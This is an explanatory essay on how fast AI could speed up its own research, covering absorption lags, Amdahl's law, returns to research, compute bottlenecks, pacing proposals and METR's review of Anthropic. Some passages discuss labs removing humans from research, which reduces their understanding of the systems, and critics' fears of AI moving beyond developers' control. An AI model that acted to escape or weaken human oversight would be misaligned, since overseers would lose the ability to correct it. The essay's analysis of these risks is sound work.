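Here *L*/*d* is the number of doublings that people have missed. If they are 12 months behind and AI doubles in value every 12 months, they have missed one doubling. With a *k* of 2, their judgement exactly makes up for it and the ratio is 1. If AI instead doubles every three months, and people are just as good at their jobs and as quick to adopt AI as before, they have missed four doublings, a factor of 16. Their judgement makes up for one of these, so AI alone is 8 times as valuable as people using AI.

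For people who are 12 months behind, the ratio is:

| AI's value doubles every | *k* = 2 | *k* = 1.5 | *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 12 months | 1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 months | 8 | 10.7 | 16 |

People are ahead where the figure is below one. The longest lag at which they stay level is *d* × log₂ *k*. With a *k* of 2, that is 12 months when AI doubles yearly and three months when it doubles every three months. When *k* falls to 1, people's judgement adds nothing, so any lag leaves them behind. Even with the newest model, they would only match what it does without them, so faster adoption can't put them ahead.

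In the three-month case, people's output would still grow 16-fold every year, but they would remain 8 times behind. The ratio grows only if AI starts doubling faster, people take longer to adopt it, or their judgement adds less.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. If value grew in proportion to task length, people with a 12-month lag and a *k* of 2 would have gone from 1.6 times behind to 4 times behind. But an AI that can do two-day tasks isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one that can do one-day tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide.

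The calculation leaves out several things that could make the gap smaller or larger:

- The lag may not be fixed. A firm that spends a year reorganising its work around one model might switch to the next in an afternoon, and AI can help with the reorganising. A much more capable model might also require a bigger change than the last.
- AI alone has to be put to work too. It needs computers, customers and often legal permission, so the calculation exaggerates the gap in places like hospitals, where AI can't simply start treating patients.
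- People may not be able to handle everything AI produces. If they have to check each result themselves, *k* will fall as the number of results grows.

### People slow the research until a laboratory removes them

AI research also has steps that people have to do, and these limit how much AI can speed up the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If people must do a share *h* of the work and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole runs faster by a factor of

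1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and people must still do 10 days of that work themselves. If AI does the other 90 days' work ten times faster, that part takes nine days. The whole project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster than before. However fast the AI becomes, the people's 10 days remain, so the project can never run more than ten times faster.

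| AI's speed on its share | People do 10% | People do 1% | AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times faster | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

As long as people stay involved, their failure to keep up slows the takeoff, contrary to the usual claim. But it also gives the laboratory a reason to remove them, and that reason gets stronger as AI gets faster. Suppose people do 10% of the research work. If AI is ten times as fast as they are, giving it their share almost doubles the pace of research. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, doing so makes the research about 100 times as fast.

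How suddenly the pace rises depends on how the laboratory hands over the work to AI. Christiano expected people to be adding very little by the time they dropped out. If AI is 100 times faster than people, and people's share of the work shrinks from 10% to 1% and then to nothing, the pace rises from about 9 times the original to 50 and then to 100. A laboratory might instead keep people in charge of a tenth of the work as a precaution, then give this up when a rival gets close. The pace would then jump from about 9 to 100 times the original in one step.

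Anthropic has already run into this problem. As its engineers used AI to produce more code, human code review became a bottleneck. A version of Claude now also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic calculates that running this check on every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Staff also have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

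Removing people from the research also makes it harder for them to understand the system it produces. One Anthropic employee said that everything works on some days, but on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." People who stop reviewing the work lose a chance to learn how the new system behaves, just as it starts to change faster.

### Unused abilities come as a surprise

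Most people judge AI by what they have seen it do. If the organisations around them barely use it, they have little reason to prepare for the next model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes political institutions as very slow. He writes that AI could hardly program four years earlier and now produces most of the code at the leading AI companies. A parliament that looked at AI once in each five-year term could have missed this change.

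If AI's value doubles every six months and a country ignores it for two years, the first AI it uses will be 16 times as valuable as the one it could have started with. If people had adopted each model as it came out, they would have gone through four smaller changes and learned from each. For the same reason, Cotra worried in the debate with Narayanan that companies might leave most deployment until late in the takeoff.

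AI can also affect a country that hasn't adopted it. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model to look for vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software, and the model found more than 10,000 serious ones in the project's first weeks. Anthropic says the hard part of cyber defence is now fixing flaws quickly enough, rather than finding them. An organisation that never used AI would still need those fixes, because attackers could use AI to find the same flaws.

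But people can prepare for AI without adopting it. A government can test a model, or require companies to disclose what it can do, long before hospitals and schools use it. And heavy use doesn't guarantee preparation, since someone who uses AI every day to write emails may have no idea how well it does AI research.

### Fast absorption inside the laboratories

A fast takeoff depends on AI laboratories absorbing AI extremely well. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and by May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. If the laboratories had been as slow to adopt AI as factory owners were to adopt electricity, AI would have done little to help them build later models, and everyone else would have had more time to adapt. So the link between a fast takeoff and a failure to absorb AI doesn't hold for the laboratories, though it may well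 hold for everyone else.

The gap is widest when laboratories absorb AI quickly and everyone else absorbs it slowly. Suppose AI's value doubles every 12 months if laboratories are slow to use their own models, and every four months if they use them immediately. People outside the laboratories with a 12-month lag and a *k* of 2 would be level with AI in the first case and 4 times behind in the second. To be level in the second case, they would have to cut their lag to four months.

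Some outsiders are much further behind than others. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI can do and the value most people, businesses and countries get from it. OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much "thinking power", and so computing power, as a typical user. This measures how much AI they use, not how much useful work they get from it. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026) warns that a few countries could pull ahead and leave others behind in a way that is hard to reverse. Osborne runs OpenAI's programme for countries, and OpenAI profits when they use more AI, but the arithmetic supports his warning. Suppose one country is six months behind the newest AI and another is 30 months behind. If the value of AI doubles every year, the first country's AI is worth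 four times as much as the second's. If it doubles every three months, the first country's AI is worth 256 times as much.

Anthropic expects that even if AI research becomes fully automatic, most people's lives will change more slowly than its laboratory does, because elections still take time and so does learning the long-term effects of drugs. These delays would protect people from some kinds of change, but they would also slow any response to changes that aren't delayed, such as new ways to attack software.

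### Giving people more time

People outside the laboratories could narrow the gap by adopting AI faster, or governments and laboratories could slow AI down, which means making *d* longer in the arithmetic above. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies should slow their progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He mainly wanted more time for safety research, but also for public debate. Cotra argues more directly for time to absorb new technology, and would welcome a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200.

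Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, outlines a five-part law that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model from November to at least January.

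In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo call such a wait a "deployment lag", because a laboratory has to do its research with older models. A government or company creates this absorption lag on purpose in AI research, the one area where fast absorption speeds up everything else.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much this would delay a superhuman AI researcher and AI that beats top experts at nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much it would delay superintelligence.

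| What the wait delays | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a 60–90 day wait |
| AI better than top experts (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months, for a 60–90 day wait |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak evidence. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even a delay of 126 days is only about a third of a year, and Amodei had hoped for one or two years.

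Delaying a training run gains even less time if research continues. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay gained two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), annawang warns of an "algorithmic overhang", in which researchers keep finding better methods during the delay and the next training run can use them all at once. The delay can still be useful in other ways. Anthropic says it let the company move more staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

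A few months could still make a large difference to people outside. If a 12-month takeoff took 16 months and AI went through the same number of doublings, *d* would rise from three months to four. For people with a 12-month lag and a *k* of 2, AI's lead would fall from 8 times to 4 times. They would lose some of that benefit if the wait also applied to public releases, because a two-month wait could raise their lag to 14 months and leave them 5.7 times behind. Holding a model back only from AI research would therefore help people keep pace more than holding it back from everyone.

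### Objections to pacing

Many critics think the waits are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond Anthropic's control. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by only 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. He thinks Anthropic should stop without waiting for its rivals. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

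If only one company waits, its rivals still set the pace. Anthropic accepts that a slowdown could make the world less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It says it would probably slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, but training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex process of arms control. A waiting period within one country would be easier to check. In annawang's version, it starts on the date a company sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, but this would do little about laboratories abroad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, but thinks Anthropic encourages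 other companies to race by trying to stay in front.

Others object to Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, in Scientific American, reports that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, and that sceptics saw the call as business strategy. The Straits Times attributes Anthropic's choice of 14 days, when Amodei recommends at least 60, to investor pressure. These are good reasons not to rely on voluntary promises, but they are weaker objections to a law that every company has to follow.

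A different kind of pacing would let companies continue until outside auditors found their safety arguments unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. A fixed wait slows research without anyone first having to judge a safety argument. But it ends on schedule whether or not the model is safe, so it isn't enough on its own.

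Safety research could also get more computing power without slowing AI progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computers among research on making AI more capable, safety research and customers. In the model, if the laboratory moves computers from customers to safety research, mostly early on, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. That is within one percentage point of the best plan Gan tested that also cut research on capabilities. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody can yet check. The plan would also leave people outside the laboratory with less AI to use and no extra time to learn to use it, since AI would still improve at full speed.

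## Whether AI research can speed itself up without limit

Pauses and waiting periods matter most if AI research would otherwise keep getting faster by itself. In Yudkowsky's reactor, the chain reaction grows or dies away depending on whether a number, *k*, is above or below one. Economists use a similar number, *r*, for research, and several groups have tried to measure it for AI.

Researchers mostly ask what would happen if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed and only the software improved. If progress kept accelerating even then, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. It could happen sooner than other kinds of intelligence explosion because it wouldn't require building new chip factories first.

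### What *r* measures

Software efficiency is how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing. The returns to research, *r*, are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort means doing as much more research on the problem as has already been done.

Once AI does the research, efficiency also determines how many AI researchers can run at once. If each needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many.

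If *r* is 1.2, efficiency doubles 1.2 times when cumulative effort doubles, so the workforce becomes 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as large. The next doubling of effort takes twice as much work, because the cumulative total is now twice as large. The larger workforce finishes it in 2 ÷ 2.3 of the time the previous doubling took, which is 13% less. With an *r* of 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.74 times as large, and the next doubling takes 15% more time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

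If the first doubling of effort takes a year, the later ones go like this:

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for endlessly many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18 months | 42 years | Unlimited |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 3.5 years | Unlimited |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | Unlimited |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 3.4 months | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 3.6 | 2 months | 3 seconds | 1.2 years |

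The last column follows from the arithmetic, even though it looks absurd. In the same way, a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on adds up to one. On a graph, efficiency would climb towards a vertical line, called an asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that efficiency follows the equation for a while, until something stops it.

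An *r* below 1 doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either, because *r* describes how the loop's speed changes, not how fast the loop starts. Suppose AI adds so many researchers that the first doubling of effort takes one month. Even with an *r* of 0.8, ten doublings of effort would then take about 20 months. Efficiency would double eight times in that period, a 256-fold rise. At the recent pace of roughly threefold a year, the same rise would take five years.

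Most of these studies use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of efficiency = *δ* × (research effort)^*λ* ÷ (efficiency)^*β*

Here *δ* is a constant. *λ* is at most one, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. *β* is higher the faster ideas become harder to find. The returns *r* equal *λ* ÷ *β*.

For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, *r* is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, but because of duplication, this alone would make progress only 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast. Ideas also become 2^0.5, or 1.41, times harder to find, so efficiency grows about 7% faster than before.

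### Estimates on both sides of one

Davidson has worked on this with colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson put *r* between 1 and 4. The same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Across that range, the tenth doubling could take anywhere from 42 years to three seconds, as the table above shows.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these figures with others, including some from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. It also includes an earlier figure from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, which uses computer chess.

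| Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Several fields of AI (Forethought) | None given | 1–4 |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Epoch AI) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Four of the five ranges reach or cross the threshold. The exception, for language models, is weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks, because Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers on language processing, which misses work in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which help engineers train very deep networks and owe a lot to computer vision.

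They also estimated *r* using data from OpenAI. After ChatGPT came out, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, effort grew slightly faster than efficiency, and *r* is about 0.96. But this estimate leaves out what OpenAI learned from academics and other companies. Academic research probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise *r*.

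All these estimates also apply Jones's equation far beyond its original use. He devised it for whole economies, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. In a software intelligence explosion, the AI workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and nobody has seen how research responds to growth that fast.

### When researchers need computers too

The calculation of *r* above assumes that research needs only researchers. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't add chips. Whether compute becomes a bottleneck depends on how well researchers can substitute for it.

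Inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A team with few chips might think harder about which experiments to run, or learn what it needs from small ones. Inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other. If every idea needs a large test run, a million extra researchers will mostly be waiting for chips.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory raises its compute per researcher by roughly *σ* percent. The inputs are substitutes when *σ* is above one and complements when it is below one.

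At exactly one, research output follows the Cobb-Douglas form, where *K* is compute and *L* is research labour:

output = *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*)

The weight *γ* is compute's share of research spending if markets are competitive. Ho and Whitfill put it at about two-thirds. At that value, a thousand times as much labour on the same chips raises output only tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. Output still has no ceiling, but the feedback is much weaker. The loop accelerates only if (1 − *γ*) × *r* is above one. With *γ* at two-thirds, every estimate of *r* is divided by three, so the 1.89 for language models becomes 0.63. An explosion would need an *r* above 3, which only the upper ends of the widest ranges reach.

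The more general constant-elasticity form allows any value of *σ*:

output = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

If compute and labour have equal weights and compute stays fixed, extra labour multiplies output by:

| *σ* | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | Unlimited |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
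| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If *σ* is even slightly below one, output has a ceiling, much as the remaining human steps limit the speedup in Amdahl's law. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a *σ* of 0.83 (a *ρ* of −0.2) and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days. The explosion wouldn't be endless, because the pace would fall again as ideas got harder to find.

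History is evidence against a very low *σ*, at least for compute in general. The amount of compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if compute and researchers were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit by now. This argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, because those models have been growing too.

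### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (July 2025), gave the first published estimate of *σ* for AI laboratories. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that responded by using ten times as much compute per employee would have a *σ* of 1, and one that used 380 times as much would have a *σ* of 2.58.

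Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Then they replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by the compute used to train its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

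The two results differ because the price of compute fell while frontier experiments became more expensive. If compute gets ten times cheaper but a frontier model needs 100 times as much of it, each full-size experiment costs ten times more. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. In the baseline, they bought more compute as it got cheaper, which suggests that it could replace researchers. In the other version, they kept paying for experiments as these got more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

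Both estimates are fragile. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below the threshold, where an explosion becomes implausible.

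If *σ* is below one, the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as research goes on. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, and nothing like that has happened.

The frontier-experiment version seems closer to how laboratories work, since they can't rely on small tests alone. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reports that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. More efficient algorithms don't increase the number of full-size experiments a laboratory can run, because they increase the effective compute for research and for training by the same factor.

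AI could still ease the bottleneck by getting better at predicting large results from small tests. If a run using a thousandth of the compute gives a reliable answer, a laboratory can do 1,000 experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens. To affect that, the predictions would have to keep improving, so that ever smaller tests were enough.

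### How long one trip round the loop takes

Experiments also take time, and some have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many researchers like Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. Jones's equation leaves out this delay and treats every improvement as immediately available to the whole workforce.

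In August 2026, Ord worked out what happens when the delay is included. He uses "generation time" for the time one trip round the loop takes, from an AI to the better AI it helps build. Each trip can improve AI by only a finite amount, so growth can reach a vertical asymptote only if infinitely many trips fit in before some date. Ord proves that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- The generation times, added together for ever, come to a finite total.
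- The improvements, added together for ever, grow without bound.

If the generations take 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and so on, infinitely many of them fit into a year. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but only finitely many fit into any finite period. About 12,000 fit into the first ten years.

Meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, AI improves by a vastly larger factor on every trip, but generation times shrink in the slower way just described, so there is no asymptote. In another, each trip adds less than the last, but generation times shrink very slightly faster than in the first, and growth reaches an asymptote.

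No laboratory could train and test a model instantly. Some loops are very short, such as when an AI rewrites the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. But improvements to the scaffold soon run out if the model inside it stays the same. Each round of improving pre-training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines would take decades. Ord thinks each loop will eventually reach a minimum time, which would rule out an asymptote.

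Very fast growth remains possible. Suppose the first generation takes six months, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month, and every generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last. Capability rises about 2.25-fold in the first year. After a little over four years, a new generation arrives every month, and capability rises about 130-fold a year.

Ord describes this growth in phases. It starts as the steady exponential growth that human researchers produce, speeds up as AI shortens each generation, and settles into a much faster exponential once generation time stops falling. It then levels off at a ceiling, which could be well below the best intelligence that physics allows. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth could stay faster than exponential even with a fixed generation time, but it still wouldn't become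 infinite in a finite time.

How soon a minimum generation time matters depends on *r*. With an *r* of 2, if the first doubling of effort takes a year, the fifth would take about three weeks. If training a model takes longer than that, Jones's equation by then includes help from AIs that haven't been built yet. But the first four doublings of effort would already have doubled efficiency eight times, a 256-fold rise in under two years. With an *r* of 1.2, doublings would take at least a month for about the first seven years, so a one-month minimum would change little during that time.

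The law Amodei proposed would also set a minimum time between generations. If a company had to wait 90 days before using each significantly better model for research, it could go through at most four generations in a year. Ord warns that AI research could be dangerously fast even without an explosion. If AI simply made everything ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as humans used to make in a decade.

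### More researchers or better ones

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If a model can't design a good experiment, a million copies of it may not be able to either.

In October 2026 he therefore split AI progress into two parts, efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI does, on tasks it can already do, per unit of computing used to run AI researchers. This excludes the computing used to test their ideas. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

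If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the workforce doesn't grow. So an explosion needs both parts to improve fast enough, and the slower one determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli gives each its own version of *r*:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

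capability returns = rate at which people's share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − *σ*) × growth of research effort)

In this model, *σ* describes how easily one research task can replace another, and its baseline value is 0.61. Both returns have to be above one.

Continuous growth rates of 0.92 a year for AI efficiency and 0.86 for research staff give returns to research of 1.07. This means each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the feedback loop.

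Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the number of hours a skilled human needs for tasks that AI completes half the time. He then estimates how research work is spread across short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. From these figures, he calculates capability returns of 3.45.

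The 60% figure depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. But choosing a research direction and finding out whether it was right can take months. If those long projects are harder to automate than the trend suggests, capability could become the limit.

To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. Efficiency returns were above one in 56% of them, capability returns were above one in 85%, and both were above one in 49%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence and much of that evidence is poor.

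The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli's baseline combines four estimates of yearly efficiency improvement. Three are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold, but the fourth is about 9%. The highest estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the lowest alone would give about 0.1.

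The lowest estimate comes from researchers who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. This was the product of a 2,700-fold gain from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training and a gain of only 2.6-fold from changes that help equally at any scale. This is a serious problem for a software-only explosion, in which scale wouldn't grow. If most past gains came from better ways to use ever larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might find far fewer.

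Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would make an explosion less likely. Correcting two other omissions would make one more likely. AI that was much better than people at choosing research directions would count only as more efficient, and in the model AI never takes over the last human tasks. If it did, the capability condition would no longer matter, and an explosion would again depend on efficiency and experiments.

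### Measurements that would settle the question

A laboratory speeding up isn't enough to show that *r* is above one, because its chips and staff are growing too, and AI can make research faster for a while even if *r* is below one. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited period can prove that growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future path. Growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% after that is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued there would still be no asymptote.

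A measure of AI progress can also mislead by becoming infinite. If an AI's success rate on a set of tasks rises from 99% to 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, though little has changed. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still be bad at learning something new.

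For decisions about pausing, the next few doublings matter more than whether AI research can speed itself up without limit. If the first doubling took a year, the fifth would take about ten months with an *r* of 1.07 and just over twelve with an *r* of 0.99. The compute bottleneck could make a much larger difference, and experiments could measure it. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to estimate *σ*.

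Such a trial would be most useful if it also varied the amount of AI labour. One team might get ten times as many AI researchers and the same amount of compute for experiments, while another got ten times as much of both. If they made similar progress, compute wouldn't be much of a bottleneck. If the first team did no better than before, more AI researchers would be nearly useless without more compute.

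Laboratories could also take improvements that worked in small runs and test them at several larger sizes. If most still worked, AI could do much of its research with little compute. The largest test would need a frontier-scale training run, which few organisations can afford. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's essay doubts that such experiments would add much to existing research, and would rather study the obstacles, such as AI's need for so many examples, that stop it from doing particular research tasks. Studying those obstacles would help with Tadepalli's capability condition, but it wouldn't show how much compute the research needs.

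Ho and Whitfill would also measure how much software progress comes from better data. They think an explosion would be less likely if most of the progress comes from data. The study that Patel commissioned found that data had contributed more than model design. But Patel thinks AI can improve data too, so an experiment would have to test whether AI can keep doing so without help from people.

AI companies could report the other missing figures now. For efficiency, Tadepalli wants better data on how quickly frontier models get cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, and on how much faster this happens when research effort increases. His best current figure comes from the prices of a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their generation times, separately for pre-training and for the reinforcement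 learning that follows it. If those times stopped falling while the gain per generation stayed the same, AI research would no longer be accelerating.

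## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the closest look outsiders have had at the pace inside an AI laboratory. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The effect on researchers is less clear, with estimates of their uplift ranging from about twofold to about tenfold.

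### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

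*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, but it learned when new models became available to most of Anthropic's employees, including models that never went on sale. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor before the public knows it exists.

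Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR had the right to disclose when it did so. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers speed up, which is believable, since a rival would pay a lot to know what makes research faster. Still, the redactions leave everyone else relying heavily on METR's judgement, which METR itself considers far from ideal.

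Bot Mutiny lists two other problems. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

### The index behind the estimate

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

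The answer depends a lot on how METR does the analysis:

| Version | Speed-up | Months of old-pace progress in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | About 24 |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fit the data about equally well.

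METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth.

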